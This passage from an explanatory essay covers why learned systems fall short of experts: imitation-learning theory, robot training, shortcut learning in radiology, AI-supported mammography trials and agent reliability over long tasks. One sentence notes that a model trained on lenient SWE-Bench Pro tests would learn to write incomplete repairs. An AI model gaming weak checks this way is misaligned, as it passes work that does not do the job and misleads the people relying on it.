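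After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, the program in the kart game never fell off the track. In Super Mario Bros., the DAgger program covered an average distance of about 3,000 out of a possible 4,250 or so, much further than one trained by behaviour cloning. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) applies the same idea to language models that carry out tasks over many steps.

### How later theory changed the bound

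For more than a decade, the T² bound was a standard argument for consulting the teacher during training. That analysis counts right and wrong actions. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that behaviour cloning can do much better with log loss, which penalises a program more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the teacher's action. With n demonstrations, log loss reduces the guaranteed bound on the program's loss from the order of T²/n to T/n. If only the final outcome counts, rather than every step, the bound no longer depends on the length of the task. The paper also proved that, without further assumptions, consulting the teacher during training cannot improve on this.

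This result holds only if the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, the program can represent the teacher's behaviour exactly, and the program shares what it learns across all steps of the task. Human teachers often don't meet the first condition, and later work shows what happens when the others aren't met either.

*To Distill or Decide?* (2025) studied learners that could observe less than their teachers. Their losses grew strongly with the length of the task under behaviour cloning, and less under DAgger. The paper suggests that a mismatch between learner and teacher may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of demonstrations. The program in Super Mario Bros. had this handicap, because its teacher could read the game's internal state while the program had only features of the screen.

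Teachers also make mistakes, and in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked how many demonstrations a program needs to match what its teacher would have achieved without them. If the program learns only from recordings, the number can grow exponentially with the length of the task. When the teacher makes a mistake on 10 percent of steps, only about one in 38,000 demonstrations of 100 steps is free of mistakes. If the program can ask the same teacher about the situations it encounters, the number of rounds needed grows only with the square of the task's length.

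Robots have a further problem because their actions are continuous. A language model picks the next word from a list, so it can match its teacher exactly, but a robot that copies the angle of a joint will nearly always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error in use can then be exponentially larger than the error on the training data, even in a stable system, where small disturbances die out by themselves. The proof covers programs that turn each situation smoothly into a single action. Programs can avoid the problem by committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) or by choosing at random among several plausible movements. More varied demonstrations also help. But if disturbances grow by themselves, as when balancing a pole, no method that learns only from recordings can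 rule out exponential growth in error.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) estimates how much chunking can reduce errors. In its worst case, errors over T steps grow as 2ᵀ for a program that chooses one action at a time, and as (k+1)^(T/k) for one that commits to k actions at a time. Over 20 steps, chunks of five reduce the factor from about a million to about 1,300.

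All these results describe worst cases, and ordinary tasks can be easier. When Foster and colleagues trained programs to copy a simulated walking robot, performance didn't get worse as the task got longer, even though walking requires continuous movements. The theory shows that copying can fail badly on long tasks, but we need experiments to find out whether it does in practice.

### Robots that learned from people

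Robots that handle objects are a good test of how the source of training limits what a system can reach. People usually record demonstrations by steering the robot's arms remotely, and a network learns to copy the recorded movements.

Programs trained mainly this way still fail often. *RoboChallenge* (2025) tested several of them on 30 tasks with real robots and found an average success rate of 22 percent. The rate was 42 percent on tasks that only involved picking something up and 8 percent on tasks with soft objects. The *Qwen-RobotManip Technical Report* (June 2026) reported a score of 45 percent for its own model on these tasks and 37 percent for a rival. Each model had to handle all of a given robot's tasks with a single program. None of these figures can be converted into a share of human performance without a human score.

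*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) does include one. Its robots arranged flowers, folded T-shirts, plugged in a phone charger, assembled a stool and packed a phone in its box. They learned first from demonstrations, then through a form of DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and takes over when it goes wrong. Finally, the robots practised by themselves, while people only reset the scene and recorded whether each attempt succeeded. After a failure, the software searched the fleet's successful attempts for moments that resembled the seconds before the failure, and trained the network more heavily on what the successful robots did in those moments.

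The researchers tested each program 120 times per task on two robots that had contributed no training data. Six people also attempted each task 20 times by remote control.

| Training | Average success | Share of the people's score | Failures compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 36.3% | 45% | 3.3 times |
| Demonstrations and corrections | 81.0% | 100% | About the same |
| The robots' own experience added | 97.3% | 121% | One seventh |
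| People steering the robot | 80.6% | 100% | |

These results are close to what the theory predicts. Copying alone left the robots far below people, corrections brought them level on average, and practice took them past. After corrections, the robots succeeded 60 percent of the time with the charger, compared with about 72 percent for people, but they were slightly ahead at packing the phone. The human baseline is also low, because people would presumably do far better with their own hands. The first row isn't evidence of a plateau, since more demonstrations might have improved the result.

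Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) report similar gains from practice in *π\*0.6*, a paper from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. They say that imitation can at best match its demonstrations. They trained a second network to predict how many steps remained until success, and used it to label past actions as better or worse than expected. The robot's network then learned from all the attempts and their labels, and in use it was instructed to choose actions like those labeled better. On the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, this roughly halved the failure rate compared with training on demonstrations. Two rounds of 300 practice attempts, without human corrections, raised the success rate for folding T-shirts and shorts above 90 percent.

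*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) reports an increase from 43.4 to 75.1 percent across four tasks when a robot practised with feedback from a network that predicts the results of its actions.

The developers ran all three of these tests themselves, on tasks they chose. Independent testing is growing. *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a public ranking run by a non-profit foundation, with 18 real-world tasks and human experts as a reference. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute, used blind, randomised trials to compare programs. The limited number of trials also leaves uncertainty. The fleet robots succeeded with the charger in 117 of 120 attempts, but their true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 93 to 99 percent.

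### Doing better than the teacher

Even a program that only copies others can sometimes outperform them, if it copies many of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on records of chess games, and it sometimes played better than every player in the records.

Lowering a model's temperature, a setting that controls how often it picks an unlikely move, can make it play better than the people it learned from. Suppose each of 100 players has a 60 percent chance of finding the best move in a position, and their errors are spread over ten different moves. A model that copies their habits faithfully also finds the best move 60 percent of the time. At a very low temperature, it nearly always plays the most popular move, which here is the best one. This works only if the players make different mistakes. If most of them make the same mistake, the model will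 usually make it too, and lowering the temperature will make it do so more often.

Similarly, if several doctors label the photographs for the mole program and their mistakes are random, the program can become more accurate than any of them. If they all misjudge the same kind of mole, the program will learn that mistake. If the labels come from laboratory tests of removed moles instead, the doctors' judgement doesn't limit the program's accuracy.

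A program can learn a game without a teacher through self-play, in which it plays against copies of itself. The rules determine who won, and training makes the winning side's moves more likely. The opponent improves as fast as the program does, so the games never become too easy to learn from. The first AlphaGo began by copying human games. In October 2017, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games and started from random moves. After three days of self-play, it won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. DeepMind also trained a network to copy human games, and it predicted professional players' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did but played worse.

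Developers now train language models in a similar way on mathematics and programming. The model writes many solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers or runs tests on the code, and training makes the successful solutions more likely. Engineers call this learning from verifiable rewards. It may partly explain why FrontierMath scores rose so quickly, although the scores can't show how much each part of the training contributed.

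The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds, because it learns from its successes. The checker, instead of a teacher, limits what the model can learn. Some tests in SWE-Bench Pro accept incomplete repairs, and a model trained on tests like those would learn to write incomplete repairs.

### Ng's argument about human level

In *Machine Learning Yearning*, Ng argues that progress usually slows once a system passes human level. Until then, people can supply correct answers for training and explain the system's mistakes. In Ng's example, when a speech recogniser writes "pear" where the speaker said "pair", engineers can ask what a listener uses to tell the two apart. Human performance also shows the minimum improvement that is possible. If a panel of doctors errs on 2 percent of images and a program errs on 10 percent, the program can improve by at least 8 percentage points. Once the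 program errs on 1.5 percent, nobody knows how much further it can improve.

Ng allows an exception. A speech recogniser may beat people on average because it copes better with noise, but still do worse than they do on fast speech. Engineers can then still use all three kinds of help on recordings of fast speech.

If his argument is right, progress should slow near 100 percent of human performance, not at 60 to 80 percent. A system at 70 percent should still improve quickly, because people can correct it, explain things to it and set a target for it.

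IBM's record on Switchboard fits his prediction. The company cut its error rate by nearly a third between 2015 and 2017, when machines roughly matched careful transcribers, and by only about a fifth over the next four years. This is one company's record on one test, and mistakes in the reference transcripts could also have slowed its progress. Chess doesn't fit, because programs kept improving until they were hundreds of rating points above any human. But chess programs can learn from the results of their games, so they never needed the kinds of help that run out.

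### Which tasks should stall

On this account, a program is most likely to stall below human level on long physical tasks that it learns only from recordings, particularly if the teacher can observe more than the program can and mistakes are hard to undo. Surgery learned from videos of surgeons would meet all of these conditions. The level at which a program stalls depends on the task's length and the program's error rate, and the theory gives no reason to expect 60 to 80 percent in particular.

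A program that a person can correct as it works should get close to that person's level if most mistakes are recoverable. Where people supply the answers, as in translation or photo labelling, progress should slow near their level, or somewhat above it if they make different mistakes from one another. Games, formal proofs and protein shape prediction don't have this limit, because rules or laboratory measurements determine what is right.

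Dangerous work is hard to learn through practice because practice includes failure. When the fleet robots began to practise by themselves, they failed about one attempt in five, and the worst result was probably a dropped phone or a badly folded shirt. A car can't learn that way on a public road, nor can a surgical robot on patients. Both have to practise in simulation or under close supervision, and a program can't learn to handle a rare hazard from a simulator that leaves it out.

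## When the metric is simpler than the job: the case of radiology

A learned system can match experts on a metric and still be unable to do their job when the metric measures an easier task. Radiology, in which doctors diagnose patients from X-rays and other scans, is a well-documented example.

### Three ways a score can mislead

A metric is usually a proxy, a quantity that people measure because the thing they care about is harder to measure. The linguist Christopher Potts, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *Grading on a Curve?* (2020), points out that nobody cares how well a system labels a test set that already has labels. They want a system that lets people achieve more. The gap between a metric and the job has three main sources:

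1. The metric leaves out part of the job, as the mole program's score leaves out most of what a dermatologist does.
2. The system relies on a cue that predicts the right answer only in the data its developers collected. Researchers call this shortcut learning.
3. The cases change once the system is in use, which is distribution shift. Another hospital may have different cameras, or patients with darker skin.

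A shortcut can raise a system's score without making it better at the job. Suppose the hospital's doctors tend to photograph worrying moles with a ruler beside them. Half the photographs show moles that a doctor should remove, and a ruler appears in 90 percent of those and 10 percent of the rest. A program that only detects rulers gets 90 percent of the test photographs right, compared with 72 percent for the original mole program. At a clinic where nobody uses rulers, it would clear every mole, including the dangerous ones.

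Nothing in the training procedure prevents the model from relying on rulers in the photographs, which are easier to detect than irregular borders. Holding back a test set doesn't help, because those photographs come from the same hospital and contain the same rulers. Collecting more photographs there doesn't help either.

Shortcuts and distribution shift often appear together, since a shortcut goes unnoticed until the cases change. But a shift can also make a system that uses no shortcuts less accurate, for example if the system moves to a hospital that treats a disease that was rare in the training data.

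### Hinton's forecast

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should "stop training radiologists now". He said that deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, would outperform radiologists within five years. According to Nautilus' *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022), he compared them to the cartoon coyote who has run off the cliff but hasn't looked down.

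He was nearly right about the scores. In 2019 researchers presented CheXpert, a network trained on about 250,000 chest X-rays that estimates the probability of each of several conditions. It did better than two of three radiologists on five conditions, and better than all three on three conditions. Three radiologists are a small sample, but a larger comparison described below also favours the network.

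He was wrong about the jobs. In the 2022 Nautilus essay, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus observed that no radiologist had been replaced. Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026) reports that this was still true in 2026, and that the number of radiologists is projected to grow by at least 26 percent over the next three decades. About three quarters of the roughly 1,400 AI medical devices that American regulators had authorised by early 2026 were for radiology, so a shortage of products doesn't explain why radiologists haven't been replaced.

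### Recognising the hospital

Two years after Hinton's talk, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) gave one reason for caution about the scores. The researchers trained networks to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospitals, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and Mount Sinai in New York. They then tested the networks on X-rays from both hospitals and from a hospital system in Indiana.

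Their metric was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect network scores 1.

| Trained at | Tested at NIH | Tested at Mount Sinai | Tested on the two mixed | Tested in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | | 0.725 |
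| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The first two rows show distribution shift. On Mount Sinai's X-rays, the network from NIH scored 0.107 lower than the one trained there, and on NIH's X-rays, the network from Mount Sinai scored 0.033 lower than the one trained there. Neither network did significantly worse on Indiana's X-rays than on those from the site where it was trained, but the Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, too few to detect a moderate drop in performance.

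In the last row, the network trained at both hospitals scored 0.931 on the mixed X-rays, higher than the 0.733 and 0.805 it scored on the two halves of the mixture. The mixed score is higher because 34.2 percent of Mount Sinai's X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2 percent of those from NIH, so a network can raise its score by recognizing which hospital an X-ray came from. X-rays from different hospitals look different enough that another network Zech and colleagues trained identified the hospital more than 99.9 percent of the time.

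If we pick one sick and one healthy patient at random from the mixture, there is about a 73 percent chance that the sick patient is from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, and a 25 percent chance that both are from the same hospital. A rule that ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one gets the first group of pairs right and half of the second, for an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule, which uses no information about the lungs. A patient's hospital does help predict their risk, but doctors already know which hospital it is.

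The researchers confirmed the explanation by building artificial training sets, each with 10,000 patients drawn from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was equally common at both, the network did about as well in Indiana as on test patients from the two hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one, the network did better on test patients from those hospitals but not in Indiana.

The network's score of 0.815 in Indiana was no lower than its scores within each of the hospitals whose data it was trained on. The drop from 0.931 therefore reflects an inflated first score rather than ability lost in Indiana.

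### Shortcuts in the pandemic

The problem was even worse in networks for detecting COVID-19. Developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so a network could use any difference between the collections to tell the two groups apart. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee trained networks in the same way and found that most of the networks' performance came from shortcuts. Diagnostic Imaging's *Shortcuts are bad even for AI* reports that accuracy fell by half on X-rays from elsewhere.

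Testing a network at another hospital may not expose a shortcut, because the same shortcut can work there too. Zhang, Griner and colleagues showed in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) that an X-ray's contrast and sharpness, which depend on the machine and its settings, can serve as shortcuts. If two hospitals both use portable machines for their sickest patients, a network that recognises portable X-rays will do well at both.

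Developers can discourage shortcuts by training networks on annotations more detailed than one label per X-ray. *Rethinking Annotation Granularity for Overcoming Shortcuts in Deep Learning-based Radiograph Diagnosis* (2021), a study of several hospitals, compared the two approaches and reports that the detailed annotations reduced the use of shortcuts and helped most on X-rays from outside hospitals.

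### Better predictions, no better diagnoses

Even a network that is more accurate than most radiologists may not help them. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose X-rays from 324 past patients at Stanford. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, with CheXpert's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which CheXpert used. For each possible finding, the radiologists gave a probability and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

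Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers. A condition counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50 percent. Accuracy in this experiment therefore means agreement with the panel, which is a proxy for whether the patient has the condition, although the results held when the researchers defined the reference answers in other ways.

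CheXpert had an AUC of 0.85 and was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's judgement would have reached 0.88. But when the radiologists saw the predictions, they took 4 percent longer and were no more accurate on average. Their answers moved 18 percent closer to CheXpert's, so they hadn't ignored the predictions. The clinical history did help, bringing their answers 4 percent closer to the panel's.

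Gains and losses cancel out in the average. CheXpert's predictions helped when it gave a condition a very low probability, or when the radiologist was unsure. They did harm when CheXpert gave an intermediate probability, or when the radiologist was already confident that the condition was absent.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists revise their opinions. The model uses odds, the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent:

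log(new odds) = b × (evidence from the AI) + d × log(own odds)

An ideal reasoner has b and d equal to 1, and counts only the evidence the AI adds to what the reasoner already knows. The radiologists' b was below 1, so they gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

Suppose a radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the probability of pneumonia at 50 percent, or odds of 1 to 1. If CheXpert's prediction reflects only that shadow, the estimate should stay at 50 percent, because the radiologist has already taken the shadow into account. Suppose the prediction would triple the odds if it were independent evidence. Counting it in full would then wrongly raise the odds to 3 to 1, or 75 percent, and counting it at half weight would still raise them to about 1.7 to 1, or 63 percent.

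Agarwal and colleagues prove that underweighting alone cannot make a decision worse, because the radiologist still moves in the right direction, just not far enough. Double counting can make a decision worse because it may move the radiologist too far or in the wrong direction. They conclude that, unless training can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, and seldom to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction.

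*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI advice too little weight in a separate experiment, where the AI gave a recommendation instead of a probability. But people can also follow bad advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong suggestion from an AI. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 percent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 and 20 percent correctly. The two findings are compatible, because someone who gives good advice too little weight may still give far too much weight to wrong advice.

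Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, blame the tool's design. They argue that CheXpert's developers built it to read scans like a radiologist, not to work with one. It had no access to the patient's history and couldn't explain its output, so a doctor who disagreed could only accept or override its number. They also overstate the result by writing that the radiologists' accuracy declined. The experiment found no improvement on average. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment included no tool designed for collaboration, so it doesn't test this.

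### Screening for breast cancer

The best evidence that AI can help radiologists comes from a Swedish trial called MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI support. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, a commercial program scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10.

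Screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 in the standard group, and radiologists did 44 percent less reading. Ya Libnan's *AI helped doctors find 29% more breast cancers* (2026) adds that 53 of the 76 extra cancers were invasive, and these were mainly small and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

The number of cancers found is a risky proxy, however. A screening programme can raise it by finding growths that would never have harmed anyone, whose treatment then does harm for nothing. The trial's main measure was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which come to light after a clear mammogram and before the next round of screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, give the final results:

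| | With AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The rate of interval cancers was 12 percent lower with AI, but the uncertainty ranges from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the new method if they could rule out a rate more than 20 percent higher, and they could. This shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure and takes far less work. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* goes beyond this evidence by claiming "fewer missed cancer cases" in its headline, since chance could explain the difference between 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without it.

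The improvement in sensitivity is statistically significant, but it partly repeats the earlier result. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by the total of those and the interval cancers. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, the same number as the standard group, the 76 extra cancers found at screening would still have raised its sensitivity to 78.4 percent, accounting for more than two thirds of the gain.

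Screening with AI found 76 more cancers than standard screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between screening rounds. Chance may explain part of the difference. The rest would be cancers that standard screening will find in a later round, or that would never have been diagnosed. If most are the first kind, earlier treatment may save lives, but the MASAI trial has not shown any effect on deaths.

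MASAI may have gone better than Agarwal's experiment because its program had a task closer to its metric. Screening means judging whether a mammogram looks suspicious enough to call the woman back, and most of the evidence for that is in the image. The program also determined how much human attention each mammogram got, which partly follows the division of labour that Agarwal and colleagues recommend. But the two studies differ in the disease, the program and the number of readers, and MASAI's results don't separate the effect of sorting the mammograms from that of marking them.

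### Newer systems

According to AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, MASAI was the first randomised trial of AI-supported mammography to finish. A larger British study will test whether software can replace the second radiologist, a bolder change. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the study is enrolling 700,000 women at 30 sites. The study has no results yet.

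Other developers now want AI to draft the whole report. Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, reports that radiologists made significantly fewer major errors when they used a drafting tool from Aidoc, in an evaluation of more than 20,000 scans. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency in Research Study* makes a stronger claim for specialised models that produce text from images. The company ran them on 237,905 scans that radiologists had already reported on without AI. Expert radiologists then reviewed a sample of the findings without knowing whether each came from the model or the original report. The models raised the number of confirmed findings by about 40 percent on average, and preliminary rates of serious error were no higher than in the original reports.

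That would put the models ahead of ordinary practice on this measure, but Mosaic sells the product and ran the study itself. The study also used old scans, so it can't show that any patient would have had better treatment.

### A limit of learning or the wrong target

Most of the disappointment in radiology came from the choice of target. CheXpert beat most radiologists on its metric, rather than stalling at 60 to 80 percent of their performance, but their diagnoses didn't improve as a result. Most or all of the drop in Zech's network's performance in Indiana occurred because its earlier score was inflated. In both cases, a better network of the same kind, trained toward the same metric, could have scored higher without reducing the practical problem.

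Distribution shift is closer to a real limit of learning. The networks from NIH and Mount Sinai did worse at each other's hospitals because their training data covered too few kinds of machine and patient, much as a small training set covers too few kinds of mole. Further training on local data can help. SimonMed (2026), a chain of American imaging centres, says that training one model on 150,000 of its own scans raised the model's sensitivity to lung nodules from 62.6 to 80.8 percent, with a modest loss of specificity. This is the company's own figure, and some of the gain may come from the model flagging more scans. A hospital that installs a system without testing it on its own scans can't assume that the published accuracy applies to its patients.

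A third part of the shortfall comes from information that isn't in the image. *Accurate and intelligent diagnosis of pediatric pneumonia using X-ray images* tested standard networks on X-rays of children whose type of pneumonia doctors had diagnosed using laboratory and clinical evidence as well as the images. The networks did much worse on these X-rays than on a public dataset, particularly at telling viral from bacterial pneumonia. The change of hospital may account for some of this, but if the two diseases look alike on an X-ray, more X-rays won't help a network distinguish them. The researchers' own system also uses blood tests.

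Mosaic's models already receive earlier scans and clinical context, which CheXpert lacked. Repeating Agarwal's experiment with such a model would show how much the missing information mattered. If the radiologists still did no better with its help, the main problem would be how people combine a prediction with their own judgement, which a more accurate model wouldn't fix.

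## From an average score to reliability over many actions

Most scores for learned systems are averages over separate cases. But a car or a robot takes thousands of actions in a row, and a single bad one may kill somebody. The relevant measure is then reliability, the probability that the system does what is required every time over a stated number of actions, hours or miles. Reliability can be poor even when the average score is excellent.

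### The product rule

Suppose a system gets each step of a task right with probability p, and its failures are independent, meaning that a failure on one step doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. The chance that it gets through n steps without a failure is then pⁿ.

| Success per step | Over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
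| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Systems with 99 and 99.9 percent accuracy look almost the same on a test of single steps. Over 100 steps, the first fails nearly two times in three and the second about one time in ten. To keep the same chance of success on a task ten times as long, a system needs one-tenth the error rate per step, and each tenfold reduction may take hundreds of times as much training data.

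### Failures that cluster and failures that someone repairs

Real failures are rarely independent. Two care robots might both get 99 percent of their steps right on 100-step tasks. The first fails at random moments, so it completes 37 percent of its tasks. The second fails only in one home out of a hundred, where it can't handle the furniture and gets every step wrong, so it completes 99 percent of its tasks.

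The two robots make the same number of wrong moves, though the second looks much better. The second robot's mistakes all affect the same patient, day after day, and trying again won't help that patient. One failure can also lead to another, as when a program that has learned only by copying a person strays into situations the person never faced.

Correcting errors before they do harm makes a long series of actions more reliable. If a robot fails on 1 percent of steps, and a nurse notices and undoes nine in ten of those failures in time, the rate of harmful failures is 0.1 percent. The chance of getting through 100 steps without harm rises from 37 to 90 percent, the same gain as raising the robot's own success rate from 99 to 99.9 percent per step. This only works if the nurse can act in time and doesn't overlook the same things as the robot. A second copy of the robot's network would be a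 poor substitute for the nurse, because it would probably make the same mistakes.

### How reliable a driver is

Vance's 2022 essay estimates how reliable people are at dangerous work. The United States has about one road death per 100 million miles driven. If a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, that is one fatal decision in 10 billion, or 99.99999999 percent reliability (the essay's figure has one nine too many).

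She compared this with about 99.9 percent for the best programs on MNIST, an easy test of reading handwritten digits. Redwood Research, an AI safety group working on worst-case performance, had reached about 99.997 percent with its text-generating models. Drivers would still fail some 300,000 times less often than those models. The same method gave one fatal mistake in a billion for airline pilots and one in 60 million for cosmetic surgeons.

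The figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess. At one decision per mile, the driver's failure rate per decision would be one in 100 million, and at 1,000 it would be one in 100 billion, though the number of deaths would be the same.

ArthurB, a commenter on Vance's essay, raised the deeper problem that few of a driver's decisions are matters of life and death, because another decision can correct most of the wrong ones. Suppose a driver makes 100 decisions per mile and gets one wrong, but only one in 100 million of these mistakes is fatal, because the driver steers back, somebody else brakes or the road has a wide shoulder. This driver gets only 99 percent of decisions right and still causes just one death per 100 million miles. Two of the ten nines then come from good decisions, and the other eight come from the driver's corrections, other people and the engineers who designed the road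 and the car.

So the comparison with MNIST mixes two kinds of failure, because it counts every misread digit but only those driving mistakes that nobody corrected and that led to a death. Measured crash rates per mile avoid this problem because they count the same outcome for people and machines. They still need a human baseline, and ArthurB also pointed out that the national average includes drunk and exhausted drivers. If robots replace taxis, the average taxi driver, who is probably sober, is the fair baseline.

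Vance called her figures rough, but her main point doesn't depend on them. The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, a handful of them ambiguous, so it can't distinguish a program that fails once in a million images from one that fails once in a billion. That difference matters a great deal for a car that makes many decisions a mile.

### METR's time horizon

Better data exist for AI agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps with tools such as a command line. METR measures how long a task an agent can complete, using mostly software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks:

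1. Skilled professionals attempt each task, and the average time of their successful attempts (a geometric mean) becomes the length of the task.
2. The agent attempts each task, normally six times.
3. METR fits a curve to the results, S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where S is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply it falls.
4. The 50 percent time horizon is h, the task length at which the curve passes through one half. The 80 percent horizon is the shorter length at which it passes through 80 percent.

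METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes how hard a task an agent can manage, measured by how long the task takes people. The name misleads people into thinking that the agent can work alone for two hours, but agents usually finish several times faster than people. The human times also come from people new to the project, so a regular employee might need less time.

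*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons.

### A half-life for agents

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) proposed the simplest explanation for the shorter horizon, which is that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. This is the product rule with minutes in place of steps. The chance of success is 2^(−t/h), where t is the length of the task and h, the half-life, is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time. Doubling the length of a task therefore squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50 percent chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25 percent chance of finishing a two-day task.

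The model predicts every other horizon from the 50 percent horizon. The 80 percent horizon is about 0.32 times as long as the 50 percent horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99 percent horizon is about a seventieth as long.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in METR's first paper, had a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes. Its predicted 80 percent horizon was 19 minutes, close to the 15 minutes METR measured. The prediction was much less accurate for Claude Opus 4.5. In late 2025, METR estimated its 50 percent horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, so its predicted 80 percent horizon was about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes.

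In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve, the Weibull, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)ᵏ) and s sets the timescale. The failure rate is constant when k is 1 and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1. For every model k was below 1, mostly around 0.6. For people it was 0.37, so they would do better than agents with the same 50 percent horizon on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

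With k at 0.6, the predicted 80 percent horizon for Opus 4.5 drops from 93 minutes to about 44, still well above 27 minutes. Ord said he was "pretty puzzled" by Opus 4.5 and suspected that the data for any single model are too noisy to explain.

The choice of curve matters much more at high reliability. The table shows an invented agent whose 50 percent horizon is 10 hours under all three curves.

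| Required success | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 1 h 46 min |
| 90% | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 38 min |
| 99% | 9 min | 31 s | 1 min 55 s |

At 99 percent reliability, a safety engineer would get answers that differ by a factor of 17 for the same agent. Ord reports a larger disagreement on METR's real data, where the Weibull gives a 99 percent horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve. The two fit about equally well in the range METR can measure, so we can't tell from the data which is right.

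### Does the risk really fall during a task?

If the failure rate falls during a task, an agent that has worked safely for an hour is less likely to fail in the next hour than it was in the first. But METR's curve can't show that the rate falls. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same curve even if the failure rate within each task is constant or rising.

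Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 90 percent chance that the agent gets through each hour without failing, and half are hard, with a 10 percent chance. Over one hour, the agent succeeds on half the tasks. Over two hours, it succeeds on 81 percent of the easy ones and 1 percent of the hard ones, or 41 percent overall. If every task had the same 50 percent chance each hour, it would succeed on only 25 percent. The risk seems to fall with time because nearly all the later successes are on easy tasks, even though the risk stays constant within each task.

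Running the same task several times helps separate the two explanations. Zhao applied this method to METR's published runs and found no clear sign of a falling rate in any model. For the five most capable models in the older of METR's two datasets, the rate appeared to rise. In the newer dataset, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

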